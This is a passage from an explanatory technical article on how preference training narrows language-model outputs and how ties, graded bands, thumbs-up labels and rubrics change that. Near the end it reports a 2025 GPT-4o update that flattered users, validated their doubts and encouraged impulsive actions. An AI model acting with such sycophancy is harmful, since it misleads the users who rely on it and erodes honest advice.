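For long answers, the estimates of alpha also can't go straight into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For example, if the log-probabilities of two 200-token stories differ by 0.1 per token, they differ by 20 in total. With an alpha of 0.57 per token, the reward differs by 0.057, and at beta = 0.1 the bias multiplies the more typical story's advantage by about 1.8. Using the total of 20 instead would multiply it by e^114, which is absurdly large. The data are therefore much stronger evidence that the bias exists than that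 its effect on stories has any particular size.

In four other preference datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that the preferred answer was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. They didn't match these pairs for correctness, so better answers may simply have been more probable. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the datasets, which suggests that replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't remove the pattern. Collecting more data doesn't remove it either. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes, *Verbalized Sampling* implies that a reward model can estimate people's preferences perfectly and still reproduce the bias, because the bias is in the preferences.

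### Similar answers within and across models

If tie-breakers work this way, chatbots should give similar answers repeatedly, and they do. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for stories starting "Without a goodbye", three replies in a row began with a woman named Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when asked to choose among options that should be equally likely, models gave the same one more than 94% of the time. For some prompts, the favorite's odds relative to a rival option were over a million times what they should have been.

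Jiang and colleagues ran a larger test on 100 open-ended requests from real conversations. They sampled 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on which two models were compared. The 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time fell mostly into two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

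Answers to the same request share a topic, so some similarity is inevitable. Jiang and colleagues give a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers paired at random from the whole collection, but most of those pairs cover different topics. A better comparison would be 50 people's answers to the same request. Without it, we can't tell from the scores exactly how much more alike the models' answers are than people's would be, though two main metaphors among 1,250 answers are hard to explain by topic alone.

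The study also doesn't explain why different models agree. Raters may share tie-breakers, the models' training text may overlap, or one model may have been trained on another's outputs. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a case where the cause was in the examples a model imitated. Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the data used for its later training.

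Measuring a model at successive stages of training helps separate these causes. Zhang and colleagues measured how much poems by Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, differed in meaning. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and 10.8% after DPO. Preference training with DPO roughly halved the remaining variety, as the theory of typicality bias would predict, but the larger drop came during supervised fine-tuning.

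In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that the training stage affects output diversity less than one might expect. They compared two versions of Olmo 3, an open model, on 15 tasks. Both versions went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data.

| Change in variety, as a share of the base model's | Think version | Instruct version |
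|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

The Think version imitated the answers of only two other models, which probably explains its steep early drop in variety. DPO then had little left to remove. The comparison with the Instruct version is imperfect because that version's fine-tuning started from the Think version, not the base model. Still, DPO can narrow answers a great deal when earlier training has left them varied. Neither this study nor the one on Tulu 3 changed how raters or judges handled equally good answers, so neither shows how much of the narrowing came from forced choices.

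*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models, on some datasets, produce answers that are more varied, rather than more uniform, than the ones they are supposed to match.

Models also keep much of their variety after training, even when their usual answers don't show it. When Zhang and colleagues asked Tulu 3 for several poems at once, each with its probability, the variety score stayed at about 30% throughout training. The probabilities may not be necessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking a model for all the answers worked about as well or better.

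### When less variety is a loss

Some loss of variety comes from removing mistakes. The poor policy said "brown" 20% of the time, and a policy that never says "brown" is both less varied and better. To test this explanation, Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers and measured the loss of variety among all answers and among correct answers only. Removing mistakes can't explain a loss among correct answers, so any loss there was genuine narrowing.

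Genuine narrowing made up 83% of the loss on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions about format, and 57% to 64% on math problems. On short programming tasks, it made up 38% of the loss on MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval. The HumanEval figure may be too low, because it comes from a general measure of text similarity. Measures designed for code showed that the Think version's correct HumanEval programs had become very similar in structure.

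Even a user who needs only one working program benefits from variety if the model can try again, because repeating nearly the same program does little good if the first one fails. Given one attempt at each HumanEval task, the Think version solved 87.7% of tasks and the Instruct version 81.2%. Given 16 attempts, the Instruct version solved 98.2% of tasks at least once and the Think version 95.7%.

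Agreement can also hide errors. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* summarizes a study by Liu, which found that after preference training, a model's answers all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and many of its questions have one true answer, so users should want the answers to agree if they are correct. But the models that Karouzos and colleagues tested had often settled on the misconception. For every model, taking the most common of 16 answers to each question was less accurate than taking a single answer.

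Creative writing is the hardest case to judge. By one measure, 16 stories from the base Olmo model were as varied as about 7 completely different stories, while 16 stories from either trained version were as varied as fewer than 3. Yet an AI judge preferred the trained versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The improvement is probably real, since base models often ramble or ignore the request, though an AI judge may also favor familiar text. But the judge compared individual stories, so a model that gave every reader the same good story could win just as often.

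## Can recording ties solve the problem?

Recording ties solves part of the problem. If raters who see no difference between "red" and "green" can record a tie, their random choices no longer enter the data as preferences, and training can leave the balance between the two colors unchanged. But a tie doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable, and if a few raters do choose one color over the other, training can still exaggerate their preference.

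Many developers avoid ties by discarding close pairs, as the makers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 did in 2024. Pang, Zhu and colleagues still describe this as common practice in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026). They found that about half the pairs in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset rated by AI models, differ by less than one point, so a strict filter removes a lot of data. They also used DPO to train models on three samples of 5,000 pairs each, and got the best results from the sample with the widest rating gaps and the worst from the one with the narrowest.

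Discarding close pairs makes sense if the alternative is to train on them as wins. But it leaves few pairs whose answers differ in length or style but not in quality, which could teach a model to ignore length and style. Pang and colleagues suggest keeping the close pairs and training the model to imitate the higher-rated answer in each. This makes use of the data, but it still favors one answer over the other because of a tiny difference in rating.

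### Two formulas for ties

In 1967 Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to judges who can't perceive small differences. In their model, a judge perceives the gap between two answers with some random error and declares a tie if the perceived gap is below a threshold. Let s1 and s2 be the answers' strengths, where an answer's strength is e raised to its Bradley-Terry score. Then

probability that answer 1 wins = s1 / (s1 + k × s2)

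probability of a tie = (k² − 1) × s1 × s2 / ((s1 + k × s2) × (s2 + k × s1)).

The setting k is e raised to the threshold. When k is 1, the threshold is zero and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from Luce's choice axiom, which here requires the odds of a win against a loss to equal s1/s2. The Rao-Kupper model breaks this rule. Davidson also wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the square root of the product of the two win probabilities. Together these requirements give

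probability that answer 1 wins = s1 / (s1 + s2 + 2k × √(s1 × s2))

probability of a tie = 2k × √(s1 × s2) / (s1 + s2 + 2k × √(s1 × s2)).

Here, no ties occur when k is 0. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains that Davidson's model separates whether there is a winner from who wins, while Rao-Kupper's doesn't.

Chen and colleagues set k to 3 for Rao-Kupper and 1 for Davidson. With these settings, two equally strong answers tie half the time in both models, and each wins a quarter of the time. The models differ when one answer is four times as strong as the other. The last two columns of the table show the odds that favor the stronger answer if the developer drops the ties, or if the raters settle them by coin flips.

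| Model | Stronger wins | Tie | Weaker wins | Odds without ties | Odds with coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.80 | none | 0.20 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| Davidson | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

If Davidson's model describes the raters, dropping ties doesn't distort the scores, because the odds stay at 4 to 1. If the Rao-Kupper model describes them, dropping ties makes the stronger answer look nearly twice as strong as it is. Settling ties by coin flip shrinks the odds in both models. So does counting a tie as half a win, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes as an earlier practice in ranking chatbots.

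*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) proves the coin-flip result for the Rao-Kupper model in general. A reward model trained on forced, random choices between tied answers underestimates every real gap, however much data it has. In the example, the gap falls from 1.39 to 1.08. Liu and colleagues treat this as a bias to correct, and it is one when the goal is to measure quality. But it may help a little to keep several good answers in use, because a smaller gap makes the policy favor the higher-scoring answer less strongly.

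### What a tie does in DPO

Chen and colleagues built both models into DPO, where the reward margin takes the place of the score gap:

margin = beta × ln(policy's odds of answer 1 against answer 2 / reference model's odds).

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every margin starts at zero. A win pushes the margin up, and a tie pulls it back toward zero. The pull is stronger in the Rao-Kupper version than in the Davidson version. If the margin on a tied pair has drifted to 2, the pull is 0.67 with Rao-Kupper and 0.23 with Davidson. For comparison, ordinary DPO's first push on a winning pair is 0.5.

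A margin of zero means that the policy has the same odds as the reference model, so a perfectly learned tie leaves the odds of "red" to "green" at 5 to 3. Ties can therefore protect variety that the model still has, but they can't restore variety it has already lost. A model that produces "red" 99 times for every "green" before DPO will keep that ratio after learning the tie perfectly. As the previous section described, supervised fine-tuning often removes more variety than DPO does, and that loss happens before the ties are used.

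Raters also won't always agree that a pair is tied. Suppose 100 raters compare "red" and "green", and 80 record a tie, 12 choose "red" and 8 choose "green". The 20 who choose a color favor "red" by 60% to 40%, the same split that led to a ratio of 58 to 1 under forced choice. The table shows the best-fitting gap for this one pair and the resulting ratio of "red" to "green" at beta = 0.1, if the two started out equally likely.

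| Method | Score gap | "Red" for each "green" |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, Bradley-Terry | 0.41 | 58 |
| Rao-Kupper, k = 3 | 0.09 | 2.4 |
| Davidson, k = 1 | 0.16 | 5.0 |
| Rao-Kupper, k fitted to the raters | 0.22 | 9.5 |
| Davidson, k fitted to the raters | 0.41 | 58 |

With the usual settings, recording ties removes most of the exaggeration. Neither model predicts ties more than half the time, so a tie rate of 80% pulls the gap toward zero. But if the developer fits k to these raters, a high rate of ties no longer counts as evidence that the colors are equally good, and the odds under Davidson's model return to 58 to 1. This follows from a proof by Chen and colleagues that, when the raters fit Davidson's model exactly, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds by (wins / losses)^(1 / beta), regardless of the number of ties. In practice k is one number for the whole dataset,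 so a pair with more ties than usual would still get a smaller gap. Even so, a setting that fits the raters better can lead to less variety.

### Tests on translations and summaries

Chen and colleagues created tied pairs to test their method. For translation from Chinese, they had a model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the results against a human translation using BLEURT, an automatic measure of quality. The best and worst translations formed a pair with a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, they first trained a model with DPO on all the data, then treated the pair with the smallest reward margin for each prompt as a tie, which made about 15% of the pairs ties.

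They then ran ordinary DPO twice, once on the clear pairs alone and once on all the pairs, counting the slightly higher-scoring answer in each tied pair as the winner. The tie-aware versions used all the pairs. The table shows each method's best result and how far that model diverged from the reference model. An automatic judge determined the win rates by comparing the summaries with 256 written by people.

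| Method | Translation score | Divergence | Summary win rate | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 61.6 | 0 | 37.5% | 0 |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29 | 71.5% | 57 |
| DPO, ties entered as wins | 66.6 | 18 | 69.5% | 71 |
| Rao-Kupper version | 67.1 | 12 | 68.0% | 12 |
| Davidson version | 67.1 | 13 | 71.5% | 54 |

(The table leaves out one DPO run that scored 67.7 by writing translations three times as long as the human ones.)

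Treating ties as wins made ordinary DPO slightly worse, while the tie-aware versions matched DPO's best translation score at less than half the divergence. On summaries, at a divergence of 10 to 13, the tie-aware versions won about 68% of comparisons and DPO trained on clear pairs won 64%. This evidence is weaker because each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

Results were less encouraging for translation from French, which had a much smaller dataset. All the methods reached nearly the same BLEURT score, but the best Rao-Kupper run produced translations 20% longer than the human ones. It scored 31.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, while DPO on clear pairs scored 38.9. The tie-aware formulas also strengthen the training signal from clear pairs once a margin has begun to grow. Chen and colleagues didn't test these formulas without ties, so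 we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the ties.

Chen and colleagues' measurements on new translations show that ties affect how a model treats equally good answers. At beta = 1, the margins on tied pairs had a standard deviation of 7.9 after ordinary DPO on clear pairs and 1.7 after the Rao-Kupper version. A margin of 7.9 changes the odds between two equally good translations by a factor of about 2,700, and a margin of 1.7 by a factor of 5.5. At beta = 0.1, however, even the Rao-Kupper version's typical margin of 1.3 changes the odds by a factor of about 440,000. Tied answers are supposed to keep their old odds, but this holds only loosely for whole translations that the model hasn't trained on. Chen and colleagues also didn't measure how varied the outputs were, and a low divergence is only indirect evidence of variety.

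Liu and colleagues asked two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, whether the two answers in each pair of a dialogue dataset were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labeled 847 as ties and Qwen labeled 3,553, so the number of ties depends heavily on which model is judging. Models trained with a Rao-Kupper version of DPO beat models trained with ordinary DPO, and the gap widened as the share of ties in the data grew, reaching its maximum when the data contained only ties.

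That last result doesn't show that a model learned anything useful from ties. If every pair is a tie, all the margins start at zero and stay there, so tie-aware training leaves the model unchanged. The comparison then shows that an unchanged model beats one trained on false winners, which is good evidence against forcing a choice on close pairs.

### Tie-aware training in 2025 and 2026

Bradley-Terry remains the standard for reward models, as Lambert describes, but tie-aware versions have spread. *TODO* (2024) proposed another variant of DPO with ties and tested it on two larger models. *Reward Lightning* (2026) trains a reward model for videos on people's choices, including ties. It uses a Rao-Kupper formula with k at 5, which makes two equally good videos tie two-thirds of the time. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) compares a model's moral arguments in a tournament that allows ties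 and uses their Rao-Kupper strengths as rewards. But each argument still gets a single number, so reinforcement learning still favors the highest-scoring argument.

A newer approach, tie training, keeps ordinary DPO and changes only the data. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) add pairs of equally good answers that differ in some irrelevant feature, such as length. They pick each winner at random so that favoring either answer raises the average loss. If a model favors longer answers by a margin of 2, its loss on a tied pair is 0.13 when the longer answer wins and 2.13 when it loses, or 1.13 on average. With a margin of zero the loss is always 0.69, so training shrinks the margin.

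This counteracts the tie-breakers described in the previous section, such as the 60% preference for longer answers that made them 58 times as likely at beta = 0.1. If the developer adds an equal number of similar pairs with random winners, longer answers win only 55% of the time and become 7.4 times as likely. With three times as many added pairs, they become 2.7 times as likely.

Moya and colleagues tested the idea on a small Llama model that had to choose the better of two hotels. Only features such as price, distance and star rating mattered, but in the training data, irrelevant details such as the building's age almost always pointed to the better hotel too. After ordinary DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar data and 64% of the time on a reversed test, where the irrelevant details pointed to the worse hotel. With ties added to the training data, it still scored 92%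 on similar data and reached 87% on the reversed test. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, their summary of the work, reports that ties between hotels with similar irrelevant details raised the reversed score only to 77%, so the improvement didn't come just from having more data.

Ties helped ordinary DPO here but hurt it in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. Random labels are one difference, but probably not the main one, since swapping the winners and losers of all the tied summaries changed the win rate only from 58.6% to 60.9%. The tests also measured different things. Chen and colleagues measured whether outputs improved on familiar tasks, where following a shortcut does little harm, while the hotel test penalized the shortcut.

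In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) pick the ties with the largest margins, because a tie has no effect if its margin is already zero. With 500 ties chosen this way, a model scored 92.1% on a reversed hotel test, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties chosen at random. These ties were reliable because a program had changed only the irrelevant details of a hotel. With ties from human raters, a large margin could also come from a real difference that the model detected and the raters missed, and this method would then select the raters' mistakes.

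Another option is to ask raters how strong their preferences are. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, have a judge compare two preference pairs and say which shows the clearer difference. Training then requires a larger margin for the clearer pair. A model can learn from this that "red" over "brown" is a stronger preference than "red" over "green", but not that the second margin should be zero.

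### What a tie can't record

Most of these studies relied on close automatic scores, AI judges or artificial pairs rather than ties marked by people. In 2024, Chen and colleagues found no substantial preference dataset with human-marked ties and noted that instructions to raters usually ruled ties out. *Reward Lightning* shows that developers can collect such ties, at least for video. But people may press a tie button because they see no difference, are unsure or want to finish quickly. Tie training also depends on whoever decides that two answers are equally good. If confident writing fools that judge, a weak but confident answer can tie with a better one, and training on those ties will teach the model to favor confidence.

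A tie between "red" and "green" has the same effect on training as one between "gray" and "brown". In both cases the policy learns to keep the old odds between the two answers, but it doesn't learn that the first pair is right and the second is wrong. DPO doesn't hold the probabilities of tied answers steady either, because the margin depends only on their ratio. Pang and colleagues describe how DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a pair, so "red" and "green" could both become less likely while their ratio stays the same. Separate buttons for "both good" and "both bad" would record whether the tied answers are right or wrong, but the training method would also have to use that information. When Liu and colleagues used AI judges to compare finished models, the judges could answer "Both" or "Neither", but the win rates left out both replies.

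A tie also can't show that two answers are incomparable. Suppose readers nearly always prefer the repaired goldfish couplets to the originals, but call each version a tie with the joke about the fish's memory. In the Rao-Kupper model with k = 3, a score gap of 5 makes the repaired couplets beat the originals 98% of the time. The best score for the joke is then halfway between them, but even there the model predicts a tie with each version only 17% of the time, so no single score for the joke fits the readers' judgments.

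## What do graded bands and pass marks add?

A grade on a single answer can show whether the answer is acceptable. Suppose a rater puts "red" and "green" in the band "good", "turquoise" in "acceptable" and "brown" in "unacceptable". These grades show the cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable answers, which a ranking leaves out, and the rater doesn't have to rank "red" above "green" or the reverse.

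Many rating forms use bands for comparisons instead, with labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". These record how strong a preference is but, like any comparison, don't show whether either answer is acceptable.

### Cutting a hidden score into bands

Ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered grades, works for bands of either kind. For single answers, it gives each answer a hidden score and cuts the scale into bands at thresholds, which it learns from the ratings along with the scores. The probability that a rater puts an answer in a given band or a lower one is

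sigmoid(threshold at the top of the band − score).

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 2, and an answer has a score of 1. The probability of "unacceptable" is sigmoid(−2), or 0.12. The probability of "acceptable" or lower is sigmoid(1), or 0.73, which leaves 0.61 for "acceptable" itself and 0.27 for "good".

Adding 10 to every score while keeping the thresholds fixed would move nearly every answer into "good", contradicting the ratings. The same shift would leave a Bradley-Terry model's predictions unchanged. *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods* (Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort, 2014) makes the general point that a ranking model can get every label wrong without penalty if the order is right, while an ordinal regression model can't. The thresholds also apply to all prompts, so scores for poems and tax answers can be compared, provided that raters use the band labels consistently.

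To learn the scores, training minimizes a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the model fits the ratings. Three losses are common:

- The likelihood loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the rater's band. For an "acceptable" rating in the example, it is −ln(0.61), or 0.49.
- The immediate-threshold loss adds up penalties at the thresholds on either side of the rater's band.
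- The all-threshold loss adds up penalties at every threshold.

The penalty depends on u, the score's distance from a threshold, which is positive on the correct side and negative on the wrong side. The hinge penalty is 1 − u when u is below 1, and zero otherwise. The logistic penalty is ln(1 + e^(−u)), which shrinks as u grows but never reaches zero.

With the hinge penalty, both threshold losses stop moving a score once it is well inside its band. In the example, any score from 0 to 1 is equally good for an "acceptable" answer, and so is any score of 3 or more for a "good" one. With the logistic penalty, training keeps pushing "good" answers upward with decreasing force and pulls "acceptable" answers toward the middle of their band. The likelihood loss does the same. When the thresholds are fixed, it differs from the logistic immediate-threshold loss only by an amount that depends on the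 band's width, so the two push a score equally hard.

The all-threshold loss penalizes large mistakes more heavily than the immediate-threshold loss does. Suppose a rater calls an answer unacceptable but the model gives it a score of 4, which is in the "good" band. With hinge penalties, the immediate-threshold loss is 6, while the all-threshold loss is 9 and pushes the score down twice as hard. Rennie and Srebro, in *Loss Functions for Preference Levels*, compared these losses on movie ratings and got the best predictions from the all-threshold version.

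### Grading the strength of a preference

Developers have often chosen by hand how large a score gap each comparison label should represent. For Llama 2, they tried requiring a score lead of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and none for "negligibly better". In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead learn these thresholds from the data by applying ordinal regression to the gap between two answers' scores. The likelihood version of their method is the Rao-Kupper model from the previous section when the only labels are "worse", "tie" and "better" and the thresholds are equally far from zero.

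The experiments used two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, with seven labels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". On validation data from HelpSteer3, the model predicted the exact label about 55% of the time and came within one level about 85% of the time. A model trained on HelpSteer2 predicted the exact label for 30% of 448 test pairs and came within one level for 73%. By comparison, reward models trained with hand-set values, with thresholds fitted afterwards, came within one level at most 49% of the time.

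The advantage was smaller when the task was only to score the better answer higher. Across two benchmarks, two datasets and three base models, the likelihood version with symmetric thresholds had the best average in 7 of 12 comparisons, and a hand-set method led in 4 of the others. When the new model erred, it scored the worse answer higher by 0.5 points on average, versus 3.8 for plain Bradley-Terry. Some of that difference may come from scale, because Afsharrad and colleagues penalize large thresholds, which also keeps the scores small.

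Finer labels can also reduce noise. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first of two answers. If a rater must choose one, the label is 1 or 0, with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. If raters can also record a tie as 0.5, a mix of 60% wins and 40% ties has the same average and a standard deviation of 0.24. If raters could give a label of exactly 0.8, the standard deviation could fall to zero.

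In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on labels with two, three or five levels. On RewardBench, a small Llama model chose the better answer 76.7% of the time with two levels, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. For a larger Gemma model, the figures were 82.4%, 85.8% and 85.8%. Most of the improvement came from adding a third level, for ties. On new pairs from the training dataset, the differences were under half a percentage point.

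The experimenters produced these labels by taking a stronger reward model's estimates and rounding them at random in a way that kept the averages correct. Human raters may not be so well calibrated. One rater might say "slightly better" when 60% of people would agree, and another when 90% would. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling raters that the label means 75% of people would agree.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

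A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the simplest grade for a single answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, showed how to train a policy directly on such labels. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) borrows from the psychologists' theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and become less sensitive further away from it. For an answer with a thumbs-up, KTO tries to increase

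sigmoid(beta × (r − z)),

where r is the logarithm of the answer's new probability divided by its reference probability, and z is the policy's current divergence from the reference model. For a thumbs-down, r and z change places. "Red" and "green" can both get a thumbs-up, so nobody has to choose between them.

The push is strongest when r equals z and fades in both directions. At beta = 0.1, it falls to 18% of its maximum when r is 30 above z, and to 1% at 60. KTO therefore nearly stops pushing once a good answer has become much more likely. A thumbs-up also has almost no effect when the policy has made the answer very unlikely. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that this can protect against wrong labels but can also mean learning too little from difficult examples that matter.

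KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, accuracy on school math problems was 40.0% after DPO, 53.5% after KTO, and 50.0% after KTO with only one answer per prompt. But most of the labels came from preference pairs, with each winner marked desirable and each loser undesirable. That would mark "green" as undesirable for losing to "red", and "gray" as desirable for beating "brown". The results show that a model can learn from separate labels through KTO, but they don't test whether it learns the set of acceptable answers.

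KTO also has an implicit pass mark when people disagree. If thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels have equal weight, KTO raises the probability of an answer that more than half of users like. But Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving more weight to the rarer label. If the data contain ten thumbs-down labels for each thumbs-up, they would give a thumbs-up 10 to 15 times the weight of a thumbs-down. At a weight of 10, KTO raises the probability of any answer that more than 1 user in 11 likes. That is the average approval rate in the data, so an answer passes if it is better liked than average, whether or not the average answer is acceptable.

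Later methods keep the single labels but change how they affect training. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* describes Binary Classifier Optimization (2025), which trains the policy to separate thumbs-up answers from thumbs-down ones. Unlike KTO, it keeps making large updates on examples that the policy gets badly wrong. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to models that generate text by gradually refining it rather than word by word. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) modifies KTO and other methods to reflect how people perceive probabilities. The modified versions could match the results of training on fresh samples while running up to six times as fast.

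*ToolRec* (2026) uses KTO to train an assistant that suggests queries, with clicks as labels. A click is reasonable evidence that a suggestion was acceptable, but a user who needs one suggestion will ignore other good ones, so a missing click is only weak evidence that a suggestion was unacceptable. *ToolRec* therefore gives a missing click a large weight only if both the user's behavior and a separate measure of usefulness indicate that the suggestion was bad.

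### Adding up criteria

A rubric is a list of criteria against which a grader checks each answer. Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever, and a rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose | yes | no |
| Uses plain words | yes | no |
| Explains when to see a doctor | no | yes |
| Total, at one point each | 2 | 1 |

Adding up the points ranks answer 1 above answer 2, although nobody has decided that a correct dose and plain words matter more than the advice about seeing a doctor. If that advice were worth three points, answer 2 would score higher, by 3 to 2. Training exaggerates the difference. If the reward is the share of criteria met, beta is 0.1 and the two answers start out equally likely, answer 1 becomes 28 times as likely as answer 2.

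A pass mark can avoid this ranking. If an answer must meet all three criteria to pass, both answers fail and neither ranks above the other. But if the pass mark is a total of two points, the result still depends on how many points each criterion is worth.

In a Pareto comparison, one answer beats another only if it meets every criterion the other meets and at least one more. The earlier comparison of poems by craft and wit worked the same way. Under this rule, answers 1 and 2 are incomparable, but a new version of answer 1 that also explains when to see a doctor beats both.

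*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses these comparisons to train models on tasks with several automatic checks. In its example, program 1 passes tests 1 and 2, program 2 passes only test 3, and program 3 passes only test 1. Program 1 beats program 3, and program 2 is incomparable with both. If incomparable programs had to get equal scores, programs 1 and 3 would both have to match program 2, so program 1 would no longer score higher than program 3.

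The method considers all six possible rankings of the three programs and raises the total probability of the three that put program 1 above program 3. Program 2 can take any position in them, and its score doesn't affect the result. Programs that pass exactly the same tests also remain unranked relative to each other, so with a single test, the method only ranks every correct program above every incorrect one.

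In a small experiment, a high total score hid a near-certain failure on one check. The programs had to print "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, with a separate check for each input from 1 to 60. When the numbers were 3 and 11, only the input 33 required "FizzBuzz". After about 154,000 sampled programs, a policy trained on the share of checks passed was passing 98% of them on average but had only a 0.03% chance of getting 33 right. A policy trained with Pareto comparisons had a 99% chance. Rewarding only programs that passed every check worked even worse than rewarding the share passed, because such programs were too rare for the policy to learn from.

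The gains on ordinary tasks were smaller. The table shows how often models passed every check on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and on IFM5, which tests whether answers follow one to five instructions.

| Training signal | MBPP, 0.6 billion parameters | MBPP, 4 billion parameters | IFM5, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 62.4% | 27.1% |
| Reward only for passing every check | 41.5% | 66.5% | 56.4% |
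| Share of checks passed | 42.5% | 66.6% | 57.1% |
| DPO on Pareto pairs | 39.7% | 66.3% | 61.0% |
| Yamashita and colleagues' method | 44.7% | 67.9% | 61.3% |

On IFM5, ordinary DPO did almost as well when it used the same Pareto comparisons, so the comparisons probably account for most of the gain there. On MBPP, the training method clearly mattered too.

Avoiding a fixed exchange rate between criteria doesn't prevent trade-offs in the trained model. Yamashita and colleagues also used math problems with added instructions about the answer. With extended reasoning turned off, the model rewarded only for complete success solved 31.4% of the problems and followed every instruction in 55.7% of its answers. The model trained with the Pareto method solved 26.9% and followed every instruction in 81.4%. It met both requirements in the same answer slightly more often, at 21.4% against 20.2%, but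 someone who cared mainly about the math would prefer the first model.

Pareto comparisons also become less useful as the list of criteria grows. If two answers each have an independent 50% chance of meeting each criterion, one beats the other 59% of the time with three criteria, 11% with ten and under 1% with twenty. Real criteria are often correlated, which helps, but a batch in which no answer beats another still provides no training signal.

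### Who sets the pass mark?

A rubric's usefulness depends on its criteria. Yue and colleagues had AI judges write their own rubric for each prompt before choosing the best answer. On RewardBench 2, one small model's accuracy fell from 57% to 51%, while a stronger model's stayed at about 68%. In a sample of failures, the most common problems were missing criteria (34%) and criteria that were too rigid or irrelevant (24%). The judges wrote the rubrics before seeing the answers, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to how the answers differed. These findings concern rubrics written on the fly and don't count against those that experts write for a particular benchmark.

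If users set the standard instead, they may approve of answers that are bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. Several changes contributed, but OpenAI thinks the user feedback probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI had not caught the problem in a small trial because the users who tried the model seemed to like it.

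Even careful raters differ in how strict they are. Rennie and Srebro suggest learning separate thresholds for each rater. Suppose "turquoise" has a score of 0.5, a lenient rater's threshold is −1 and a strict rater's is 2. The lenient rater accepts it 82% of the time and the strict rater 18%, although they agree about its quality. Separate thresholds keep differences in strictness from distorting the scores, but the developer must still decide which threshold to use.

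Researchers can't detect an error that all the raters share from the data alone. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every comparison label by one level, their reward model still chose the better answer about as often, because the learned thresholds adjusted to the shift. A shared error would matter more when raters grade single answers. If every rater were one band too lenient, the ranking could stay the same while the model learned to accept bad answers.

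### Rewards near and above the cutoff

Raters disagree most about answers near the cutoff, and the choice of loss determines whether the scores reflect that disagreement. Suppose 55% of raters accept "turquoise". The formulas that Pedregosa and colleagues give put the best score under a hinge loss at 1 above the cutoff, whether 55% or 95% of raters accept the answer. Under a logistic loss, the best score is 0.2 above the cutoff at 55% and 2.9 above at 95%. The hinge loss stops pushing the score up once it is 1 above the cutoff, but the score then doesn't show how divided the raters were.

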